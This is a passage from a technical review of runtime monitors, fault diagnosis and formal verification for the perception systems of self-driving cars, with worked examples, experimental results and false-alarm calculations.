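These were early trials, and the flicker check did not transfer to nuScenes, whose two labelled frames per second are too far apart for it. More recent work has extended the idea to driving models that describe their planned actions in words. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which outputs a planned path together with a sentence such as "change lane left". A monitor checks whether the path matches the sentence. This requires a reliable sentence, and a third of the 150 examined were unreliable, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. Of the 100 paths with reliable sentences, 26 did not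 match. People judged 27 per cent of the mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 3 per cent of the matching ones.

Hand-written rules did poorly at detecting errors. A monitor with a fixed phrase list and numerical thresholds scored 0.38 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with recall (the share of real errors that a monitor catches). The best version, which scored 0.82, used a second AI model as the judge and gave that model the path's position relative to the lane, so part of the check is itself a learned network.

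### Evaluating temporal rules in real time

*PerceMon* evaluates temporal-logic formulas frame by frame. It stores recent frames in a queue and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. The queue must be long enough to cover the formula's history (how far back it refers) and horizon (how far ahead). At ten frames a second, a rule that a new object must be classified within one second has a horizon of ten frames, so the monitor may have to wait a full second before reporting a violation.

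*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to calculate from the formula's structure how far ahead it looks (its horizon), then rewrite it as a statement about the past. For example, "every request receives a grant within five seconds" becomes "if there was a request exactly five seconds ago, a grant has come since". The rewritten formula gives the same result as the original, but with a five-second delay.

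*mstlo* (2026), a newer monitoring tool, can give a true-or-false verdict as soon as the data determine it. For example, the earlier rule requires that a cyclist's score not fall below 0.6 in the next five frames. In the KITTI clip, the score drops to 0.57 after one frame, so an early verdict is possible at 0.04 seconds, while a monitor that waits for all five frames needs 0.20 seconds. Confirming that an object has satisfied the rule always takes all five frames.

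Rules that refer only to the past avoid the wait. *PerceMon*'s developers tested two of them in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the YOLO detector and a separate tracker. In one scenario a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. The consistency rule applies to any object that has a score above 0.8 and is away from the image's edges. It requires the object to have been present in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. The smoothness rule requires each box to overlap its predecessor by at least 30 per cent. Adding other vehicles to the scene increased the time per frame:

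| Average number of objects | Consistency rule (milliseconds) | Smoothness rule (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

As with STPL, the running time grows exponentially with the number of object variables. Both rules have two, so checking every pair of objects should take four times as long when the number of objects doubles from five to ten. The measured times rose 39-fold and 27-fold, so something else in the program must also add time. Even so, 0.63 milliseconds is less than a hundredth of the time between frames at ten frames a second. The test did not go beyond ten objects, and a busy junction can contain far more.

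The experiment measured the monitor's speed but not how many errors it caught. The consistency rule would cause some false alarms. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van appears suddenly in the middle of the image, which violates the rule even if the detector responds at once. Like the earlier rule about approaching cars, the consistency rule and the flicker assertion reveal a lost pedestrian only after the detector finds her again.

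Some of the same developers have since worked on monitoring directly from camera images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) estimate the quantities in a formula from the images and attach a statistical guarantee, which held in their tests on Waymo driving data.

### Locating the faulty module

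An alarm is more useful if it also identifies which part of the system may be faulty. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a method from 1960s research on computers with many processors. Its diagnostic graph has a node for each module and an edge from one module to another if the first can test the second's output. For example, the map module can test the GPS, and the test fails if the GPS places the car in a lake. A working module gives correct test results, but a faulty one may give any result.

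A graph is $t$-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than $t$ are faulty. With $n$ modules, this requires

$$n\ \ge\ 2t+1$$

so that the working modules outnumber the faulty ones. At least $t$ other modules must also test each module. The last condition prevents the tests from being concentrated in one part of the graph: for every whole number $p$ from 0 to $t-1$, any group of $n-2t+p$ modules must test more than $p$ modules outside the group.

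Suppose a monitor compares camera, lidar and radar detectors with one another while a pedestrian crosses the road. With three modules ($n=3$), the tests can locate at most one faulty module. The monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results.

| What happens | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Monitor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses her | fail | fail | pass | camera faulty |
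| Lidar misses her | fail | pass | fail | lidar faulty |
| Radar misses her | pass | fail | fail | radar faulty |
| Camera and lidar miss her | pass | fail | fail | radar faulty (wrong) |
| All three miss her | pass | pass | pass | no fault (wrong) |

When the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, the results are the same as if the radar were faulty, so the monitor would reject the radar, the only module that had detected her. Outvoting two faulty modules requires at least five modules in total, and outvoting three requires at least seven.

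Extra modules do not help locate faults unless enough tests connect them. In a ring of five, where each module tests only the next one, the tests can locate only one fault. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone found the same limit in an example system of 11 modules that estimates a car's position. Adding tests between successive readings raises the limit to three faults for the system's fastest modules, which produce three readings within 0.02 seconds. But the graph counts each reading as a separate node, so a single module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults and reaches the limit by itself.

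### The Apollo experiments

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tried the method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored its camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion module that merges their results. Every 0.3 seconds, they ran three tests on each pair of outputs, 18 in total. The tests checked whether both outputs contained the same number of objects, whether the objects' positions agreed to within 2.5 metres and whether their classes matched. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys, at different times of day and in different weather.

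The researchers compared four main ways of interpreting failed tests. The simplest treats every output in a failed test as faulty. Another treats only the less reliable output as faulty, based on a fixed ranking. A third looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results, and the fourth looks for the most probable set, using error rates learned from 1,320 training samples.

| Method | Correct about each possible fault (%) | Correct about whether anything is wrong (%) |
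|---|---|---|
| All outputs in a failed test | 84.85 | 89.09 |
| Lower-ranked output only | 92.39 | 89.09 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06 | 89.09 |
| Most probable set of faults | 93.30 | 76.67 |

The probabilistic method was the most accurate at identifying faults, but it beat a fixed ranking by less than one percentage point. Its recall was 67 per cent, so it missed about a third of the faults that occurred. Its accuracy could still exceed 93 per cent because most possible faults are absent at any moment. It did worst at detecting whether anything was wrong, since it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple method is enough for a monitor that only has to trigger a warning.

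The number of simultaneous faults that the Apollo graph is theoretically guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are. If a test fails whenever one of the faults it covers is present, the graph can identify up to five. If a test may pass only when all the faults it covers are present (two detectors missing the same pedestrian, for instance), the number falls to three. If a test may pass when any of them is present, the number is zero. Antonante and colleagues call this last kind of test the easiest to build, and they assumed it when they searched for the smallest set of faults in Apollo.

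Antonante and colleagues also staged a collision with a deer that the camera failed to detect. The radar detected it, so the comparison between the two sensors failed and raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. Because the camera and lidar agreed, every test passed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. The researchers suggest adding a test that keeps track of objects after they leave the field of view, since they are probably still there. In ten repetitions with different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.54 seconds, with no false alarms.

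Newer work tries to make faults easier to tell apart by using the robot's movement. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, then uses the robot's control inputs to help distinguish between the faults.

### How many false alarms can a car tolerate?

Ten deer encounters are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms. At ten frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If the perception system made one dangerous error every 100 hours, there would be 3,600 false alarms for each dangerous error. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

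Current monitors for missed detections are much further from being usable. *TRIM* (2026) analyses activity inside a lidar network over several frames. When it is set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a missed object, it also flags about 76 per cent of error-free frames. The paper describes practical deployment as an open challenge.

A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when the monitor flags several frames in a row. The cause of a false flag in one frame is often still present in the next, so the chance of $k$ false flags in a row is higher than the $0.001^k$ expected if they were independent. The last column below assumes that half of all false flags are followed by another in the next frame.

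| Consecutive flags required | Added delay (s) | Distance at 20 m/s (m) | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, half repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.036 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.000036 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 8 | practically 0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 18 | practically 0 | 0.07 |

If false flags are independent from frame to frame, waiting an extra tenth of a second would reduce false alarms to about one every 28 hours. If each false flag has a 50% chance of repeating in the next frame, getting below that rate takes a full second. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe similarly delayed braking for one second to reduce false alarms.

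Requiring several consecutive flags also means missing short errors. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on 92 of Alpamayo's plans, which the model can renew every tenth of a second. Requiring two flags instead of one raised precision from 58 to 88 per cent but cut recall from 88 to 60 per cent. Requiring three cut recall to 44 per cent without improving precision, which would be surprising if the false flags were independent.

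The number of frames a monitor should check before reporting a fault depends on how long the fault lasts. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults, and recommends setting the observation period accordingly. A monitor can wait several frames to report a knocked camera, because the camera stays misaligned, but a one-frame dropout ends before a three-frame rule can react. Public datasets contain few labelled sensor faults other than those caused by bad weather, so developers have little evidence for choosing the number of frames.

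Whether a monitor is accurate enough also depends on what its alarms trigger. At their strictest setting, Yu and colleagues' lane-aware monitors had a precision of 77 to 88 per cent but caught only 27 to 42 per cent of the mismatches. The researchers suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as an emergency manoeuvre. At the loosest setting, the monitors caught at least 88 per cent of the mismatches, but more than half of the alarms were false. That is acceptable if the car only saves the data for an engineer.

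### Errors that every module shares

Consistency checks compare outputs with one another, so they cannot reveal an error that all the outputs share. For example, two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label. The usual remedy is to compare sensors that work on different physical principles. Darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. A printed picture of a car has the colours of a car but not its shape, which a lidar measures.

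In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that checks for disagreements between camera and lidar networks, using a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They fixed a poster of a car to a box and placed it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network detected no vehicle. When the box entered the car's safe zone, an area calculated from its speed, steering angle and braking distance, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. The monitor ignores disagreements outside this zone because sensors with different ranges and fields of view would otherwise cause constant alarms.

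The design requires a majority of independent networks to confirm each object, but the test car had only two. Under the $2t+1$ rule, two networks are too few to identify which one is wrong, so stopping was the cautious choice. Aslam and colleagues describe the test as qualitative and give no rates of missed errors or false alarms.

Using different sensors makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. The camera and the lidar both missed the deer, and the radar could not detect it while it was outside the radar's field of view. Networks for different sensors may also learn from the same labelled scenes and so perform poorly on the same rare objects. The chance that two channels fail together equals the product of their separate failure rates only if the failures are independent.

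A system that merges the sensors' results can still fail when those sensors are faulty. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) introduced artificial camera and lidar faults into Apollo and searched for settings that led to safety violations. It found violations in simulation, and physical experiments supported their practical relevance.

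Sensors outside the car could add a more independent view. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann et al., 2024) proposes combining detections from nearby vehicles and roadside units into a common model of the scene, then comparing each car's own object list with it. A roadside camera might detect a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from every sensor on the car. The proposal is a concept without experimental results, and it would work only where other equipped vehicles or roadside units are in range. The monitor would also have to match objects from many sources and send its result by radio in time for the car to brake.

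## What can be proved or observed inside the network?

The checks in the previous section compare a network's outputs with one another or with those of another sensor. Engineers can also examine the network itself. They know all its weights, so before use they can calculate what it will output for a whole set of images at once. During operation, they can record how its neurons respond to an image and compare this with how they responded to the training data.

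### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which requires a network's answer to stay the same under all small changes to one given input. (It is unrelated to the robustness value of a temporal-logic formula.) For a classifier $f$, a given image $x^*$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, it states

$$\max_i |x_i-x^*_i|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(x^*)$$

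Every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. $\varepsilon$ is commonly between 1/255 and 8/255, or one to eight steps on the usual brightness scale. Testing cannot cover all these changes, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has more than $10^{1465}$ variants if each colour value can only stay the same or move one step up or down.

### Propagating intervals through a toy network

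Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range that must contain it. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, which reports a pedestrian if its output $y$ is above zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

The function $\max(0,z)$, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For the image $x^*=(0.5,\,0.3)$, the neurons have the values 0.8 and 0.2, so $y=0.6$ and the network reports a pedestrian. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the ranges are:

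- Inputs: $x_1$ lies in $[0.4,\,0.6]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.2,\,0.4]$.
- Hidden neurons: $h_1$ lies in $[0.6,\,1.0]$ and $h_2$ in $[0,\,0.4]$.
- Output: $y$ is at least $0.6-0.4=0.2$ and at most $1.0-0=1.0$.

The lower bound is positive, so a few additions have proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the same steps give intervals of $[0.4,\,1.2]$ for $h_1$, $[0,\,0.6]$ for $h_2$ and $[-0.2,\,1.2]$ for $y$. The proof fails, although the true minimum of $y$ is 0.2. The lower bound on $y$ combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.3$, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.7$, and no image has both values. The intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same pixel, and in a deep network the bounds can get looser with every layer.

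### Splitting into cases

The difficulty comes from $h_2$, because $x_1-x_2$ can now be positive or negative. A verifier can treat the two cases separately:

- If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $h_2=x_1-x_2$. The terms in $x_1$ cancel and $y=2x_2$, which is at least 0.2.
- If $x_1<x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and $y=x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.4.

Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. But each uncertain neuron doubles the number of cases, so ten neurons give 1,024 cases and fifty give more than $10^{15}$. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the computation that complete methods, which always reach an answer given enough time, need in the worst case grows exponentially with network size.

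Modern verifiers therefore tighten the bounds before they split. One way is to replace the bent ReLU function with a straight line that lies above it. For $\varepsilon=0.2$, this line gives $h_2\le 0.75(x_1-x_2)+0.15$, so

$$y\ \ge\ 0.25x_1+1.75x_2-0.15\ \ge\ 0.1$$

This proves the property without any splitting. The table gives the lower bound on $y$ from each method.

| $\varepsilon$ | Intervals | Straight line | Case splitting |
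|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

At 0.25, only case splitting succeeds. At 0.3, the property is false, because the input $(0.5,\,0)$ gives $y=0$ and the network no longer reports a pedestrian.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verification tools on the same tasks and equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108.

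These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Network | Input | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 numbers | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photo classifier) | 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 32×32 pixels | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 32×32 pixels | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
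| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 30×30 to 64×64 pixels | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Cut-down YOLO detector | 52×52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. The first attempts took between seconds and days per task, and some never finished. In 2026 the time limit was just under two minutes, and three tools settled every task. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, so the result for that network shows that size alone does not rule out a proof. The VGG-16 tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image.

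Proposers often remove easy tasks, so the shares in the table do not describe typical images. For the vision transformers, they also removed tasks with counterexamples that a standard search could find, so a tool that wrongly reported "proved" might go unnoticed. This matters for ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks. No other tool reported more than 123, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

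Binarised networks restrict their weights or neuron values to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. No tool proved these networks robust in any of the 45 traffic-sign tasks, which allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps. In 36 tasks, α,β-CROWN found an altered image that the network assigned to a different class. Two of the three networks classify over 95 per cent of ordinary German signs correctly, so high accuracy did not make them robust.

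The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, another leading tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They have a long-term goal for tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the networks in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove local robustness at 2/255 for 66.0 per cent. For a network with the same architecture trained for a limit of 8/255, the corresponding figures were only 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

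### Are object detectors within reach?

The YOLO tasks are the closest of these to perception in a car, but they are far from a deployed detector. The proposers replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network, and a full-HD camera frame has about 770 times as many pixels as the new network's input. The network outputs 845 candidate boxes. The property requires only that at least one box continue to report the object with enough confidence, so a network that also reported ten objects that aren't there would satisfy it. The property also applies to the raw output, before the step that discards overlapping boxes.

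Proving that a box stays in place is harder. *VerifIoU* (2024) does this for a detector that draws one box around a runway. It measures the match between two boxes by intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Enlarging a box can raise or lower this ratio, so the method needs its own way of calculating safe bounds instead of just inserting the ends of the coordinate ranges. The paper leaves YOLO and the removal of overlapping boxes to future work. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies a network of about 657,000 parameters that locates particular points on an aircraft, under partial occlusion and changes of brightness or contrast.

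*LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes formal verification as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets". Detectors of the size used in deployment therefore cannot yet be formally verified.

Even a successful proof would provide little assurance about driving on a real road, because it covers only one recorded image and its close variants. Verifiers had an average of five minutes for each YOLO task, while a car's camera may deliver ten new images a second. The variants are also very close to the original. Another set of tasks in the competition, for indoor robots, allows for camera movement, but in one example the camera moves by only a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond. A network that always gives the same wrong answer also satisfies local robustness, just as it satisfies prediction-preservation.

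### Defining a stop sign with a second network

A more useful property would be that a car brakes whenever there is a stop sign ahead, but this requires a definition of a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define it with a second network $g$, trained only to recognise stop signs. If $f$ is the network that chooses the car's action, the specification becomes

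$$g(x)=\text{yes}\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=\text{decelerate}$$

The property covers every possible image, not just those near a given one. To check it, a program writes both networks, $f$ and $g$, as a set of equations with a variable for each neuron. A solver then searches for an image that $g$ classifies as a stop sign but for which $f$ chooses an action other than the one the property requires. If the solver finds such an image, it returns it as a counterexample. If none exists, the property is proved.

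The experiments used a simpler property, that $f$ must assign a sign to a class whenever $g$ recognises that class. Xie and colleagues kept the problem small, with images of 16 by 16 pixels and three hidden layers of 12 neurons in $f$ and 5 in $g$. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied the property. For networks that classify handwritten digits, the solver found a counterexample in every case it finished. Xie and colleagues suspect the low resolution explains the success with traffic signs. Another possible explanation is that $g$ hardly ever recognises anything, which would make the property easy to satisfy, but they report no check for this.

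Because the property covers all grids of pixels, many counterexamples could be meaningless noise. To address this, Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces images well when they resemble its training data and badly otherwise, so the specification can exclude images with a large reproduction error. In a related test on digits, counterexamples found without an autoencoder often looked like random noise, while two examples found with one looked much more like digits.

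The proof covers only the stop signs that $g$ recognises. If $g$ recognises 98 out of 100 real stop signs, the proof guarantees braking for those 98, but $f$ may do anything at the other two without violating the specification. If both networks learned from data without snow-covered signs, they may well miss the same ones. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training $g$ on different data, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks as a reference. Because $g$ defines what counts as a stop sign but is itself an imperfect detector, someone still has to measure its errors on labelled images.

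### Monitoring the range of each neuron

A proof can also start partway through the network, which avoids reasoning about pixels. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method in which engineers run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a late layer. They then try to prove that no combination of values within these ranges produces an unsafe output. During operation, a range monitor raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range, because the proof no longer applies.

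Suppose that in the toy network, $h_1$ stayed between 0.5 and 1.2 for all training images of pedestrians, and $h_2$ stayed between 0 and 0.3. Whenever both neurons are within these ranges, $y$ is at least $0.5-0.3=0.2$, so the network reports a pedestrian. This holds for any image, including one without a pedestrian.

Separate ranges can also be too permissive. If two neurons always rose and fell together in training, the monitor would still accept a high value for one and a low value for the other. One solution is to sort the training images into clusters and record a set of ranges for each cluster.

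### Monitoring activation patterns

A monitor can instead record which neurons are active together. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record each neuron as 1 if its output is above zero and 0 otherwise, so four neurons might give the pattern 1011. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. During operation, it raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the class the network has chosen.

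Because a new image of a familiar sign may produce a slightly different pattern, the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in up to $\gamma$ neurons. A larger $\gamma$ makes the monitor coarser. The researchers store the patterns in a compact decision diagram, so lookup time grows linearly with the number of neurons. Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in large layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the result.

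The test network classified German traffic signs with an error rate of 3.27 per cent. The monitor covered one class, the stop sign, and a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer.

| Neurons allowed to differ ($\gamma$) | Images flagged (%) | Flagged images that were misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92 | 10.13 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 19.44 |
| 2 | 7.08 | 41.17 |
| 3 | 4.58 | 54.54 |

With exact matching, the monitor flagged a third of the images, and nine out of ten alarms were false. Accepting up to three differences reduced false alarms by 93 per cent, but the monitor then missed a quarter of the errors it had previously flagged. These figures probably come from very few images. All the percentages fit a set of 240, in which flagged errors would have dropped from eight to six and false alarms from 71 to five.

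Five false alarms in 240 images is still about 2 per cent. At ten images a second, that would produce about 750 false alarms an hour, about 20 times as many as the earlier example's monitor, which wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of frames.

### A monitor that provably ignores small changes

$\gamma$ is chosen by trial and error, and a slight change in lighting can still switch several neurons at once. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that such monitors could have unacceptable false-alarm rates, such as 1 per cent, on a laboratory race track. He builds the monitor with interval bound propagation, which calculates, for each training image, the range of values each neuron could take if every input changed by up to $\Delta$. The monitor accepts any value within these ranges.

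In the toy network, with the training image $(0.5,\,0.3)$ and $\Delta=0.2$, the sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 1.2, so $h_1$ is always active. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so $h_2$ may or may not be active. An ordinary monitor would store only the pattern 11, but the robust one would store both 11 and 10. A range monitor would likewise store the full ranges.

The monitor is guaranteed never to raise an alarm for an input within $\Delta$ of a training image. Engineers can also apply the limit $\Delta$ to the values in an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. On the race track, the robust monitor reduced false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. The scenes it was meant to flag included darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. Cheng reports that it detected such scenes at roughly the same rate as before, but gives no figure.

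The guarantee covers only when the monitor raises no warning, not what it detects. Loose intervals make a proof of local robustness fail, but here they make the monitor accept more patterns than necessary, so it could miss an unfamiliar scene. Some of the monitors Cheng tried raised no false alarms but also few warnings of any kind.

### Does "unlike the training data" mean "wrong"?

Activation monitors are one kind of out-of-distribution detector, a method that tries to identify inputs unlike the training data. The simplest detectors use only the network's output. A classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities with a formula that exaggerates differences, so raw scores of 6 and 3 for two classes become probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Dividing the raw scores by 3 first gives 0.73 and 0.27. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues applied this correction to the digit classifier mentioned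 earlier, which was overconfident about pictures of clothing. They then rejected every image whose highest probability was below 0.6, which removed many of the clothing pictures and kept most of the digits.

Another method, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a set of neuron values is from the training average, taking into account which neurons usually vary together. It can therefore detect unusual combinations that a range monitor accepts, but unlike pattern and range monitors, it assumes that the values follow a bell curve. According to the tutorial, a team from universities and industry used activation patterns in 2023 to outperform other detectors at recognising unfamiliar images.

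Such comparisons usually test whether a detector can separate one collection of images from another. With digits and clothing, this is the same as detecting errors, because any digit is a wrong answer for a picture of a shoe. On the road the two tasks differ, because a car may classify a stop sign correctly in unfamiliar light and misclassify one in ordinary daylight. TRIM, the lidar monitor mentioned earlier, was designed to find missed objects, not unfamiliar scenes, and its high rate of false alarms suggests that missed objects are hard to detect even with direct access to the network's activity.

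The 2018 experiments included a digit classifier with an error rate of 1.19 per cent, and there the results allow an estimate of how many errors the monitor caught:

| Neurons allowed to differ ($\gamma$) | Images flagged (%) | Flagged images that were misclassified (%) | Errors caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66 | 10.70 | 69 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 21.89 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 31.66 | 16 |

At the coarsest setting, the monitor raised few alarms but missed 84 per cent of the errors. Even with exact matching, it missed 31 per cent. In those cases the misread digit produced the same pattern as a training image from the class the network had chosen, so a monitor that records only this pattern cannot tell the two apart.

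## Can a simple, verifiable algorithm back up a learned detector?

Activation monitors depend on the network they are supposed to check, and they miss many of its errors. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and run a much simpler program beside it, simple enough to analyse on paper. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such safeguards because complete verification of realistic learned systems "remains out of reach".

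The usual form of such a backup is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A high-performance but unverifiable controller runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor finds that the machine is approaching an unsafe state. This does not help if a car's perception system has failed to detect a pedestrian, because both controllers work from the same faulty list of objects. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies the idea to perception itself.

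Their design has a mission layer, which is ordinary self-driving software (they used Apollo), and a safety layer. The safety layer finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that sorts lidar points into ground and obstacles by fixed geometric rules and needs no training. Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer does the following:

1. It looks for each of its own obstacles in the mission layer's list.
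2. If one is missing there, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could reach the same place within the time the car needs to stop.
3. If they could, it applies the brakes and abandons the trip until the fault clears.

### Why the backup can ignore classes

Nobody can formally specify what a pedestrian looks like, but the safety layer doesn't need that specification. To avoid a collision, a planner needs the total area that obstacles occupy. If $O_1,\dots,O_M$ are the areas of the individual obstacles, the car's position must stay outside their union $O_1\cup\dots\cup O_M$, which is the same whatever each obstacle is. The mission layer uses the class of each obstacle to help predict its movement and choose a comfortable manoeuvre.

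Bansal and colleagues reduce each obstacle to its distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross. Underestimating the distance causes unnecessary braking, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so only overestimates need a strict limit (10 centimetres plus 5 per cent of the distance in their tests). The safety layer can also ignore any obstacle completely hidden behind another, because the car would have to hit the nearer one first.

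Because the safety layer is so simple, it corrects only one kind of error, missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes to show how often such errors matter. In three of them, the automated system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. The design would probably not have helped in the fourth, the Tempe crash. Uber's software had detected the woman but misclassified her, so the safety layer would have found a match and not braked. Bansal and colleagues describe a similar case in which the safety layer releases the brakes once the mission layer reports a deer, even if the car then hits it, because the safety layer cannot judge whether swerving or braking would cause something worse.

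### The detectability model

There are no known conditions under which a learned detector is certain to find an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues derived such conditions for Depth Clustering, which they call a detectability model.

A lidar at height $H_L$ sends out beams at fixed angles below the horizontal. Number the beams from the lowest upwards and let $\xi_r$ be the angle of beam $r$. At a horizontal distance $D$, the beam's height above flat ground is

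$$H_r(D)=H_L-D\tan\xi_r$$

The algorithm goes up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is 0° along flat ground and 90° up a vertical surface. When the slope changes by more than a threshold $\alpha_{th}$ (10° in the tests) at a point, the algorithm treats that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

Now let $r$ be the lowest beam that hits an upright obstacle of height $h$. Theorem 1 states that the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of these conditions holds:

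- At least two beams hit it: $h\ge H_{r+1}(D)$.
- Only beam $r$ hits it, but the slope up to that point is steep enough: $H_r(D)\le h<H_{r+1}(D)$ and
$$\arctan\frac{H_r(D)}{D-H_L/\tan\xi_{r-1}}>\alpha_{th}$$

The term $H_L/\tan\xi_{r-1}$ is the distance at which the next beam down meets the road. With two hits, the slope must rise from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, far above the threshold.

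Suppose a lidar is 2.184 metres above the road, the height on Waymo's cars, and three neighbouring beams point 6.4°, 6.1° and 5.8° downwards. A box stands 20 metres away. The 6.4° beam meets the road at 19.47 metres, and the other two reach the box at heights of 4.7 and 15.2 centimetres. If the box is 20 centimetres tall, it intercepts both beams and the algorithm detects it. If the box is 10 centimetres tall, it intercepts only the lower one. The slope from the road point to that point is about 5°, so the algorithm classifies the point as ground and misses the box.

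Because of the gaps between beams, the smallest detectable height jumps up and down as the distance changes. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all the jumps, which gives a rule of the form $h\ge kD+b$ that a regulator could read. They also extend the theorem to sloping surfaces, hills, measurement noise and obstacles with a gap underneath, such as a car's body.

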